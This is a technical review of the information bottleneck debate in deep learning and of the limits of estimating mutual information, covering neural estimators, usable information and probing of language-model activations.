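According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded on the conference's public review site that the critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and produced a ReLU network that showed both phases. The critics tried two more estimators and still saw no compression. A third group then applied a new estimator to the critics' ReLU example and saw both phases. Following a review by Geiger, Lorenzen and colleagues count six published studies that observed compression, six that did not and nine with mixed results. More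 experiments of this kind could not have settled the dispute, because the true value of the mutual information being estimated in the tanh networks was already known.

### What the curves were tracking

Goldfeld and colleagues made I(X; L) meaningful by adding a small amount of random noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use. Activations that differ by less than the noise are then hard to tell apart, so I(X; L) is finite and depends on the weights. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable. The noisy networks were a reasonable substitute for ordinary ones as long as the noise was small. On handwritten digits, a network made about 50 errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but about 2,200 when the noise was five times larger.

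In the noisy version of the original tanh network, I(X; L) did rise and then fall. It fell when inputs with the same label clustered together, and the binned values for that network followed the same pattern. The 2017 curves therefore reflected a real effect, but that effect was geometric clustering rather than a loss of information.

Clustering did not explain generalisation either. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a second noisy network with a penalty that kept its neurons away from the ends of the tanh range. Apart from small early fluctuations, this network did not compress. Its accuracy on new data was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed, and its test loss did not rise slowly late in training as the other network's did. Although this is a single small task, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that networks must compress to generalise.

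When the analyst adds noise only to measure information, the amount of noise is as arbitrary as the width of a bin. Suppose an activation has variance 1 and the analyst adds noise of variance 0.01. If both are normally distributed, the measured information is ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.01), or 3.3 bits. If the neuron has no activation function, multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged but raises the measured information to 6.6 bits. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of networks that compute the same outputs but differ in measured information.

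### Exact values in networks with limited precision

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in principle a network can lose information without any added noise. Lorenzen and colleagues exploited this by training networks whose activations could take only 256 values, or 8 bits each. This rounding was part of the network, unlike bins applied afterwards, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly.

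They trained each version of the original network 50 times. The output layer compressed in both versions. Among the hidden layers, the last compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. Compression can therefore be a real loss of information, as the theory's defenders maintained. But whether it happens depends on the activation function, as Saxe and colleagues had found.

For handwritten digits, the exact information measured in the same experiments varied only when the researchers forced everything through a layer of two neurons, which held accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and their information was constant at its maximum in every layer but the last. Goldfeld and colleagues saw the same thing in a larger digit classifier, where nearly all of the 10,000 images remained distinct in every layer even with only two bins per neuron. A layer of 128 neurons with two bins each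 has 2¹²⁸ cells, far more than it needs to separate 10,000 images.

*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose activations have only two values, the extreme case of limited precision. It concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better generalisation, and that measurement problems make many earlier information planes unreliable, even for determining whether a compression phase exists.

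### When the input determines the label

The bottleneck objective would have a problem even if mutual information were finite and known exactly. In most classification tasks, each input has exactly one correct label. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) proves that the objective then identifies little of interest.

In the cats-and-dogs example, a summary can hold at most 1 bit about the label, and it cannot hold more about the label than about the photograph. The best possible trade-offs therefore lie on a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), followed by a flat line at 1 bit. The best choice is to keep nothing when β is below 1, and to use the label itself as the summary, at the corner (1, 1), when β is above 1. Changing β therefore only switches between those two points, instead of tracing out a range of compromises as intended.

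The points in between are no more useful. A summary that gives the label half the time, at random, and is otherwise blank holds 0.5 bits about the photograph and 0.5 bits about the label. It lies on the line, so it is an optimal compromise, but it is a poor representation of the photographs. Bottleneck optimality is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned anything interesting.

The third caveat is that the layers of an accurate classifier barely trade prediction for compression. If a classifier is nearly always right, its output holds almost all the information about the label, and by the data-processing inequality every earlier layer holds at least as much. The layers can therefore differ in how much they compress the input, but hardly at all in how well they predict the label. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that all three caveats hold approximately when the input nearly determines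 the label. This was true of the task in the 2017 experiments, where the input carried 0.99 of a possible 1 bit about the label.

### A generalisation bound with an extra term

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby recognized the problem with deterministic networks. In a section on "the crucial role of noise", they note that mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple deterministic rule from a complicated one. To address this, they treated the outputs of neurons as probabilities. Limited resolution is also a reasonable model of a network whose later layers ignore fine detail, but someone has to show that they do. When Lorenzen and colleagues cut precision to 4 bits, the networks fitted the data less well, which suggests that coarse bins discard detail the networks use.

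The theory also lacked a proof that compression helps. In later work, Shwartz-Ziv and other colleagues conjectured that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a network's error on new data and on its n training examples is at most

√[(2^I(X; L) + log(2/δ)) / 2n]

If a layer gives every input a different representation, 2^I(X; L) is the number of possible inputs, which is normally larger than n. The bound is then at least √(1/2), or about 71 percentage points, which excludes very little.

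It can also be false. Suppose the early layers of a network memorise 10,000 training labels, half of them 1 and half 0, and output 0 for every other input. L then holds at most 1 bit about X, so with 95% confidence the formula limits the gap to about 2 percentage points. In fact the network makes no errors on its training examples and is wrong on about half of new inputs. As Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, explain, the conjecture treats the early layers as if they were fixed before anyone saw the training data. They prove a bound without that assumption. Let E be the learned function from the input to the layer, and S the training set. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at most

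√[(I(X; L | Y) + I(E; S) + 1) / n]

The first term measures the information the layer keeps about the input beyond the label, and the second measures the information the learned function contains about its training data. For the network that memorised its labels, the second term is at least about 10,000 bits, so the bound is close to 1 and correctly gives no useful guarantee.

The theorem requires that the training examples and the new cases come independently from the same distribution, that the loss has an upper limit, and that there are finitely many possible inputs and learned functions. This finiteness keeps the information terms finite, but they can still be constant. The first term, for example, is the same for any weights with which a tanh layer keeps all its inputs distinct. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore add a version for binned activations, which uses the smaller binned information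 but adds 2C to the bound, where C is the most that binning can change the network's loss on any example. Wider bins reduce the information but tend to raise C. This removes the arbitrariness of the 2017 curves, because the bound now accounts for the change in loss that coarser bins can cause.

In tests on 540 image classifiers, the sum of the two terms had a correlation of 0.85 with the gap in loss, compared with 0.71 for the first term alone. The advantage nearly disappears under rank correlation, where the first term averaged over layers reached 0.85 and the sum 0.86. The researchers calculated the first term by adding noise to the activations of ordinary networks, so these correlations are also evidence about clustering. The second term depends on what training would have produced from other datasets, so they had to approximate it.

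The theorem shows that a network generalises if both terms are small, but a network with large terms may generalise too. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to limit the generalisation gap, but not a necessary one. This is consistent with the networks that generalised without compressing, and the second term accounts for those that compressed but still overfitted.

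### Where the dispute stands

For deterministic networks with strictly increasing activation functions, the mutual information itself is known to be infinite or constant, and the 2017 curves instead showed clustering at one resolution. University teaching now covers this, and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) present the information plane with warnings that compression is not universal and that binned estimates can track clustering.

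The two-phase account still has defenders. Schwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes a version of the original paper that describes fast fitting followed by slow compression in each layer. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes the debate as ongoing and attributes the inconsistent findings to the difficulty of estimation. That explanation holds for noisy networks, but in deterministic ones with strictly increasing activations the mutual information is constant, so a better estimator would not reveal any compression.

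Others have changed the theory or what it is meant to explain. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a new formulation, partly because ReLU networks generalise without a compression phase. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) links late compression to shrinking variation among inputs of the same class, and proves that this variation bounds a layer's superfluous information. This fits the clustering account well. It is still unclear whether and when clustering helps networks generalise, but researchers can study this by directly measuring distances between activations.

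### Language models

*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) extends the bottleneck approach to language models, describing their training as lossy compression and studying it with the information plane. The inputs of a language model are discrete tokens, so information about them is finite. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16,600 bits. The prompt normally determines the activations, so language models fall in the constant case. If no two prompts in a test set produce identical activations in a layer, that layer carries all the information about which prompt the model received. Any change in the measured mutual information during training then comes from the noise, rounding or grouping used in the measurement.

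Limited precision is unlikely to change this. If a model represents each position in the text by 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, one position can hold about 65,500 bits, four times the most that the 1,000-token prompt can carry. Even at 4 bits per number, a position has far more possible states than any test set has prompts.

High mutual information between a layer's activations and truth labels is therefore not evidence that the model internally represents the truth. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 different statements, half of them true, and record a layer's activations for each. If the activations are all different, they identify the statement and so carry the full 1 bit about whether it is true. An untrained network with random weights would almost certainly give the same result. So would a trained network if the researchers replaced the truth labels with 500 heads and 500 tails in random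 order, because distinct activations determine any label attached to the statements. One fix is to count only the information that a specified kind of predictor can extract, known as usable information.

The data-processing inequality also doesn't always apply between layers of these models. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, points out that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, break the Markov chain between layers. The chain holds if L is the whole sum passed to the next layer, but not if L is only what one layer contributed. In language models, later layers can also read from earlier positions in the text, so the activations at the final position in a middle layer are not a bottleneck for the answer, even if they have lost part of the document. To use the inequality, L has to include every position that later layers can still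 read.

Mutual information is easier to use with outputs than with activations. If a model chooses one of four answers, the information its answer carries about the supplied context, I(C; A), is at most 2 bits and depends on the model. Free text can bring the problem back, because if every document leads to a differently worded answer, the wording identifies the document even when all the answers mean "yes". The model's exact next-token probabilities can cause the same problem, since they are real numbers and can differ slightly for every prompt. Grouping the answers by meaning before measuring avoids this. Unlike bins for activations, these groups can be justified independently of the measurement, because they reflect differences that matter to the person reading the answer.

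## How much mutual information can be certified from samples

The worked examples so far mostly assumed known probabilities. An evaluator has only a sample of documents and answers, and for open-ended text a sample supports much weaker guarantees than the formulas give when the probabilities are known.

### The ln N limit

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every method. Take any procedure that turns N independent samples of X and Y into a number B. Suppose that B is at most I(X; Y) with probability at least 99%, whatever the distribution of the data. Then for any distribution and at least 50 samples, with probability at least 96%,

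B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

| Samples | Most that any such procedure can certify |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 bits |
| 1 million | 47 bits |
| 1 billion | 67 bits |

The mutual information between related texts easily exceeds these figures. McAllester and Stratos estimated, without a guarantee, that two related news articles of about 300 words share 120 bits, and that an English sentence and its German translation share 55 bits. Their formula implies that certifying 120 bits would take about 10¹⁷ pairs of articles.

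The proof relies on a second distribution that carries little information but produces samples that look the same. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 pairs of documents and answers, all different. The pairs may come from an unlimited supply, or they may be picked at random from a list of 50 million pairs drawn from that supply beforehand. The two cases differ only if the tester picks the same entry twice, which happens about 1% of the time. A list of 50 million entries has at most 25.6 bits of entropy, so the mutual information between X and Y is at most 25.6 bits. A procedure that is safe for every distribution must therefore almost always certify 25.6 bits or less for the list. Since the samples look the same, it must do so for the unlimited supply too.

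McAllester and Stratos build their low-information distribution differently by keeping the most probable outcomes and spreading the remaining probability over a limited number of rare ones. In both versions, the factor of 2 in the formula arises because the chance of a repeat depends on N² divided by the length of the list, so the length must be proportional to N².

The limit also applies to continuous variables, because their mutual information is the highest value that any binning can reach. Binning can only reduce the information, so a lower bound for the binned variables also holds for the original ones, even though binning caused problems in the bottleneck dispute.

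A procedure can avoid the limit by assuming something about the distribution, for example that the data are Gaussian, but its guarantee then depends on that assumption.

### Estimating with a critic

Most neural estimators train a network, called a critic, to give high scores f(x, y) to true pairs and low scores to shuffled ones, in which x and y come from different pairs. The Donsker–Varadhan bound converts the scores into nats:

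I(X; Y) ≥ E_true[f(x, y)] − ln E_shuffled[exp f(x, y)]

Here E denotes an average over true or shuffled pairs. The inequality holds for any bounded critic if the averages are exact. Belghazi and colleagues based the MINE estimator on this inequality in 2018.

The exponential term is hard to estimate from samples. Suppose scores run from 0 to 50, and in a sample of 1,000 true and 1,000 shuffled pairs, every true pair scores 50 and every shuffled pair scores 0. The formula gives 50 nats. But if one shuffled pair in 1,000 actually scores 50, a sample of this size would miss all such pairs 37% of the time. The true exponential average would then be about e⁵⁰/1,000, which would cut the bound to ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

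MINE's estimate can be too low if the critic is weak, or too high if the sample misses rare pairs. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) so describes its estimates as neither upper nor lower bounds. The original MINE paper included a theorem that a moderate number of samples is enough for an accurate estimate, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof.

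A related bound, known as NWJ after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids the logarithm, so its sample version is correct on average, but its variance can be high. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proves that with an ideal critic and n shuffled pairs, the variance is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information in nats. For 1,000 shuffled pairs, the standard deviation is at least 4.7 nats when the true value is 10 nats, and at least about 700 nats when it is 20. Song and Ermon reduce the variance by clipping extreme scores, but the clipped estimate can exceed the true value.

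### Why InfoNCE cannot exceed ln K

InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes K true pairs at a time. For each x, the critic has to pick out its partner from the K candidates:

I_NCE = average of ln [ exp f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ exp f(xᵢ, yⱼ) ) ]

The sum in the denominator includes the numerator, so the denominator is at least 1/K of the numerator, the fraction is at most K, and the estimate is at most ln K. With 16 candidates, the number used in a training reward discussed later, the maximum is 2.77 nats, or 4 bits. A critic that always picks the right partner with certainty gets this maximum whether the variables share 5 bits or 5,000.

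Poole and colleagues proved that the expected value of InfoNCE never exceeds the true mutual information, which makes it suitable for certifying small amounts. If the critic's scores stay within a fixed range and the evaluator uses fresh data, an ordinary confidence interval for an average gives a valid lower bound. For example, with scores between 0 and 5, an average of 2.5 nats over 10,000 fresh batches of 16 pairs certifies at least 2.4 nats with 95% confidence.

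InfoNCE also underestimates mutual information on average when the true value is below its ceiling. This happens, for example, with 16 candidates and an ideal critic when all documents are equally likely and the answer reveals exactly which one the model received.

| True information | InfoNCE |
|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1.85 bits |
| 4 bits | 3.21 bits |
| 10 bits | 3.99 bits |
| 40 bits | 4.00 bits |

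The shortfall arises because some of the 16 candidates are copies of the right one. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) correctly argue that InfoNCE falls short of the true value for every finite K, but their formula for the highest value it can reach gives too low a limit. For a true value of 2 bits and four candidates, the formula gives a maximum of 1.19 bits, while an ideal critic in the example above would average 1.32.

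The ceiling also limits what a high score shows. A critic needs only 4 bits to pick one document out of 16, and the supplier's name in a contract may provide them. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in video, where modelling a few objects is enough to tell the true next frame from random ones. A maximal InfoNCE score for answers about contracts would show that the answers identify their contracts, but they could still fail to reflect the clause that settles the question.

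### Subtracting two entropies

McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that can reach large values. It fits one model q(x) to X alone and another, q(x | y), to X given Y, and compares how well they predict:

estimate = average of ln q(x | y) − average of ln q(x)

Each model's average loss overestimates the corresponding entropy, so the difference between the two losses can be higher or lower than the mutual information. Suppose the true entropies are 100 bits without Y and 60 with it, which makes the mutual information 40 bits. If the models' losses are 110 and 62 bits, the estimate is 48 bits. If the losses are 101 and 75 bits, the estimate is 26 bits.

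McAllester and Stratos compared the estimators on Gaussian data with 128 dimensions, using batches of 128 samples. The results are in nats.

| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The researchers tuned each method's settings against the true value, which helped every method. The difference of entropies also used Gaussian models for Gaussian data, though models of the wrong type did almost as well. On shuffled news articles, where the true value is zero, the difference of entropies gave −2.4 bits. This is clearly an error because mutual information is never negative, but an equally large error in the other direction would look like a real result.

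### How the estimators perform in tests

Even when the true mutual information is unknown, an evaluator can check whether an estimator behaves as mutual information must. Song and Ermon proposed three checks. The estimate should be zero for independent variables. Processing the data should not increase the estimate, and adding a processed copy to the original data should not change it. The estimate for two independent copies of a problem should be twice the estimate for one.

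They applied these checks to images by estimating the mutual information between an image and its top rows. No method passed all three. The critic-based methods gave zero for independent variables, but they all failed the doubling check unless only a few rows were kept. With more rows, their estimate for two independent images was about the same as for one. A method that modelled the distributions separately gave an estimate that almost exactly doubled, but it failed the other two checks.

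*Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski et al., 2023) tested estimators on 40 tasks where the true mutual information is known, and found that the usual Gaussian tests make estimators look more accurate than they are. KSG, a popular estimator, uses distances between neighbouring data points. When only two pairs of coordinates were related, its estimate was about 70% of the true value with 5 dimensions per variable and 10% with 25. Neural estimators were more accurate on those tasks, but every method had difficulty with heavy-tailed data. Estimates also changed when the researchers re-encoded the variables in ways that preserve mutual information.

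A rising estimate of mutual information may reflect a change of encoding rather than a gain in information. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* with invertible networks, which lose no information. They trained the networks to maximise the estimated information between the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits. The true value could not change, yet the estimate rose, and so did the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the networks' output. They then trained an invertible network to make the digits hard to classify, and accuracy fell below that for raw pixels even though the network lost no information. In experiments with ordinary networks, simple critics, which give looser bounds, led to better representations than powerful ones.

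Ryu and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in 2025. They corrected InfoNCE by adding batches that contain no true partner, which lets the critic learn the actual probability ratio. The corrected version estimated mutual information more accurately, but image representations trained with it were no better (65.7% accuracy, against 66.0% for the original). The correction also removes the guarantee that the estimate doesn't exceed the true value on average.

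The most recent broad comparison, *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026), found no method that works everywhere. Nearest-neighbour estimators were best in low dimensions and needed the least computation. Critic-based estimators could not reach high values. Estimators based on diffusion models could, but they needed more data and tended to overestimate when they had too little. On one Gaussian problem with a true value of 128 nats, a diffusion estimator gave about 100. Transforming each coordinate to a uniform distribution does not change the true value, but it lowered the estimate to about 50.

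Tests on language-model representations have mostly been easier. Ryu and colleagues used a standard benchmark that pairs film reviews by sentiment and represents them by embeddings from the language model BERT. Their corrected estimator came closest to the true mutual information, which ranged from 2 to 10 bits. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025) tested a new method on embeddings of the same reviews, compressed to 16 dimensions, and found no significant advantage over critic-based methods. *InfoBridge* (2025) reports consistently strong results for another new method, including on embeddings from a protein language model.

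Foresti and colleagues point out that benchmarks that pair items by class assume that the two items share only their class and that the class is easy to identify from each item. Under these assumptions, estimating mutual information reduces to classification. Several estimators were within about 0.02 nats of the truth on image embeddings that met these conditions, but they failed on the raw images. Good results on sentiment are therefore weak evidence that the same estimators can measure how much information a free-text answer shares with a long document.

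A harder test is *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), which measures how much text adds to forecasts of numerical series. Its researchers expected correct text to score highest, followed by incorrect text and then irrelevant text. With too many text dimensions, KSG gave negative estimates. With too few, both KSG and MINE ranked irrelevant text above incorrect text. They settled on 16 dimensions, between these extremes. An auditor comparing real systems would not know the correct ranking, so could not choose the number of dimensions this way.

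### Which direction a claim needs

A lower bound on mutual information can support a claim that the answer uses the document, but a claim that no information reaches the answer without passing through the reasoning needs an upper bound. InfoNCE estimates a lower bound, so a low estimate does not show that no information bypasses the reasoning.

Upper bounds are even harder to certify from samples alone. Suppose a tester's documents and answers are independent, and none repeat in the sample. The same sample could have been drawn at random from a fixed list that pairs each document with its own answer, in which case the mutual information would be the logarithm of the list's length. The list could be arbitrarily long, and repeats become rarer as it grows. For open-ended variables, a distribution-free upper bound therefore can't be lower than the most information the variables could carry.

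Upper bounds become practical when the evaluator knows the probability of each output given each input, which a language model provides. Poole and colleagues use these probabilities to bound mutual information from both sides. The evaluator samples one answer to the same question from each of K documents, divides each answer's probability given its own document by its average probability over the documents, and takes the logarithm. In expectation, this gives a lower bound if the average includes all K documents and an upper bound if it leaves out the answer's own document.

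For example, suppose each document supports one of four equally likely answers, and the model gives the supported answer 97% probability and the others 1% each. The true mutual information is 1.76 bits. With 16 documents, the lower bound averages 1.63 bits and the upper bound 1.94. Both bounds require the probabilities the model sampled from. If the model reasons before answering, the probability of an answer is a sum over every reasoning text it could have written, so it is no longer easy to compute.

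A common shortcut compares the log-probability of the model's answer with and without the document. When the model sampled the answers with the document, the average gain is an upper bound on the information between document and answer, because the shortcut uses the probabilities without a document in place of the overall distribution of answers across documents. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever it receives any document, but gives "yes" a probability of only 0.1% without one. The gain is about 10 bits, although the answer carries no information about which document the model received. Supporting a claim that the answer depends on what the document says would require a lower bound instead.

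To show that one quantity exceeds another, an evaluator needs a lower bound on the larger and an upper bound on the smaller. The difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference between the true values. If a change in training raises the lower bound from 2.0 to 2.6 bits, the true value could have fallen from 10 bits to 3.

Ratios of these estimates are just as unreliable. Suppose an answer shares 40 bits with the prompt but only 4 with the written reasoning. In the example with equally likely documents, InfoNCE with 16 candidates estimated these amounts as 4.00 and 3.21 bits. By these estimates, the reasoning accounts for 80% of the information, but the true figure is 10%.

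### Counting a small number of outcomes

These difficulties mostly disappear when both variables have only a few values, because the evaluator can count how often each combination occurs. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) derives intervals for such variables without assuming anything about their distribution. In a test on a fair bit that is flipped in transmission 10% of the time, the true mutual information is 0.531 bits. With 100,000 samples, the paper's better method gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.516 to 0.551 bits.

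The interval widens quickly as the number of document-answer combinations grows. For 100 documents and 100 possible answers, the simpler of the two formulas gives a margin of about 7 bits from the same 100,000 samples. Mutual information can't exceed about 6.6 bits with 100 possible answers, so the interval covers every possible value.

With smaller samples, it helps to use what the evaluator knows about the experiment. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether supplying a document affects how often a model is right. The evaluator asks 2,000 questions, supplies the document for a random half, and marks each answer right or wrong.

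| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With the document | 900 | 100 |
| Without the document | 600 | 400 |

1. Overall, 75% of the answers are right, so the entropy of the verdict is h(0.25), or 0.811 bits.
2. With the document, the error rate is 10% and the entropy is 0.469 bits. Without it, the error rate is 40% and the entropy is 0.971 bits. The average is 0.720 bits.
3. The estimated information between the document's presence and the verdict is the difference, 0.091 bits.
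4. With 95% confidence for both rates together, accuracy is between about 88% and 92% with the document, and between about 56% and 64% without it.
5. Bringing the two rates as close together as these ranges allow gives 0.06 bits, and moving them as far apart as possible gives 0.13 bits.

The tester can therefore certify between 0.06 and 0.13 bits. The simpler formula of Stefani and colleagues, applied to the same 2,000 answers, gives a margin of about ±0.75 bits because it does not use the fact that the tester assigned the documents at random in equal numbers.

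The lower figure also applies to the full text of the answers, because the text carries at least as much information about the document's presence as a verdict computed from it. The upper figure does not apply to the full text, since the wording may reveal much more than the verdict. Most readers will find the accuracies of 90% and 60% easier to interpret than 0.09 bits, and the certificate adds no information beyond those accuracies.

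A tester who chooses the distribution of one variable can certify large amounts of mutual information too, because the ln N limit applies only to procedures that must be valid for every distribution. Suppose the tester hides a fresh random 100-bit code in each of 1,000 documents and asks the model to repeat it. If 950 answers are exactly right, the true error rate is at most about 6.5%, and Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 93 bits on the mutual information between the code and the answer. Without control over the distribution, no procedure could certify more than 27 bits from 1,000 samples. The 93-bit bound applies only to the code, and a model can copy the code perfectly while ignoring the rest of the document.

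## Information that is present, readable or used

Saying that a model "has" information about an answer can mean three things. The information is present if a reader with unlimited computing power could recover it from the model's activations. It is readable if a specified, limited kind of reader could recover it. The model uses it if changing that information inside the model would change the output. Studies often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another.

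Information in the prompt is almost always present in the activations of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last position. That position therefore carries all the Shannon information that the prompt contains about anything. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and random starting weights, and the result still holds after ordinary training. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, in which no two prompts gave the same activations.

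They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from a layer's activations, one token at a time. It needs the activations at every position, so it cannot recover the prompt from the last position alone, even though the whole prompt is present there. They left an efficient method for doing that to future work.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure what a limited reader can extract. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear ones. Each predictor f takes an observation x and gives a probability to every possible value y of the target. Then

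H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of log₂ (1/f(y | x)) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the same minimum for predictors that see no x. The difference, I_V, is the usable information, or V-information. If V contains every possible predictor, it equals mutual information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. Suppose an intercepted message names one of four equally likely cities. The encrypted text determines the plain text, so both carry 2 bits about the city. But if V contains only readers who understand ordinary language but cannot decrypt, the encrypted text gives them almost 0 usable bits, while the decrypted text gives them 2. Decryption raises the usable information without adding Shannon information.

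Usable information can increase from one layer of a network to the next even when mutual information stays the same. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each independently equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the target is whether they match. A linear predictor, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, does no better than chance, so the usable information for linear predictors is 0 bits. If the next layer keeps both neurons and adds a third that is 1 only when both of the others are, a weighted sum of all three shows whether the first two match, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information with the target is 1 bit in both layers.

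The data-processing inequality holds for mutual information because an unlimited reader could carry out any processing step itself, so it gains nothing from having the step done first. A limited reader can gain, so the inequality holds for usable information only if V already contains every predictor formed by applying the processing step and then a predictor from V. For linear readers, a linear step never adds usable information, but a nonlinear one can. A proof that applies the data-processing inequality to usable information is therefore invalid unless V meets that condition.

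What usable information loses in theorems it partly regains in measurement. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from N samples is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, within

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N) nats

of the true value. B is the largest size that the predictors' log-probabilities can reach. R measures how well the class V can fit random noise, and it usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If B is 5 nats, the second term is 0.09 nats for 100,000 samples at 95% confidence.

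This does not get around the ln N limit on certifying mutual information. If V includes a predictor that gives the correct overall frequencies of Y, usable information cannot exceed mutual information, so certifying at least 100 bits of usable information would also certify at least 100 bits of mutual information. For open-ended text, a class rich enough to include that predictor makes R large. The theorem helps when the target has few values and the predictors are simple. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) point out in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that, with large neural networks, there is also no guarantee that training finds the best predictor in the class.

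Their own results show that the amount of usable information depends on the reader. They studied product listings on Etsy and an AI agent's decisions about which products to select. After ChatGPT's release, the listings contained 0.143 bits more information about those decisions that a language model could use. A study with human readers found little or no change.

Two variants are useful for faithfulness claims. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what activations add to a baseline B:

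I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X)

Suppose the target consists of two random bits, the baseline reveals the first, and the activations reveal the second. Each source provides 1 bit of usable information about the target, so subtracting one score from the other gives 0. The conditional measure correctly gives 1 bit, because both of its predictors receive the baseline as input.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) develops the pointwise version, which is the single-case measure described earlier with the probabilities taken from the best predictors in V. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) average such scores to find shortcuts in datasets. In one dataset, where models must judge whether one sentence follows from another, the full text had 0.969 bits of usable information for the model they tested, and the words shared by the two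 sentences had 0.289 bits by themselves.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates structure that a limited observer can learn from what looks random to that observer. Its example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play from the rules of a game and no human data. Those rules contain almost no information in Shannon's sense, yet the trained network contains a great deal of structure. The paper's measure concerns how much a model can learn from a dataset, so it does not show whether an answer came from a document.

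### What a probe shows

A probe is a small predictor trained on a network's activations. It measures how much usable information the activations contain about a fact, relative to the class of probes the researcher chose. A high score shows that this class can extract the fact from the activations. It doesn't show whether the probe computed the fact itself, whether the fact was already readable from the input, or whether the model uses it.

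Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, address the first of these problems by training the same probe on random labels. Each word keeps its random label throughout, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the random one has a selectivity of 5 points, and most of its success could be memorisation. Linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as multi-layer probes and were more selective. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that low selectivity does not prove that the representation lacks the property.

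*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) accounts for information that the input gives away by reading a probe's score against a floor, which is what a chosen set of simple inputs already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies, which requires them to infer how much the true effects differ between studies. A probe for the studies' total precision explained 64% of its variance, but only 40% on new data with more sampling error. The score dropped because the data had become less informative, while the representation was as good as before. The ceiling had fallen from 82% to 47% and the floor had risen from 1% to 9%, and the probe recovered 78% of the gap between them on the original data and 82% on the new data.

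Garg also rechecked four well-known studies that used probes to argue that language models represent geography, the state of a board game, truth and their users' demographics. Some of the claims held up against a floor computed from the input text, but the text itself largely explained others.

Testing whether a model uses a readable fact requires an intervention. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets of several types. Probes could read each position's nesting depth, but removing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. The models instead relied on attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to read from earlier positions. Blocking the single link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs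 by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4.

The paper concludes that the models encode depth but don't use it for prediction. Its further tests complicate this conclusion, because interventions inside the attention mechanism showed that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes. Removing a direction at one point in a network can show only that the network doesn't need it at that point.

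A model can also use information that probes can barely read. In transformers that count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer positions that influenced the count even though probes could barely read the count there. A probe's failure to read information is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it. The paper also found the reverse in the final layer, where probes could read the count at positions that no longer had any influence.

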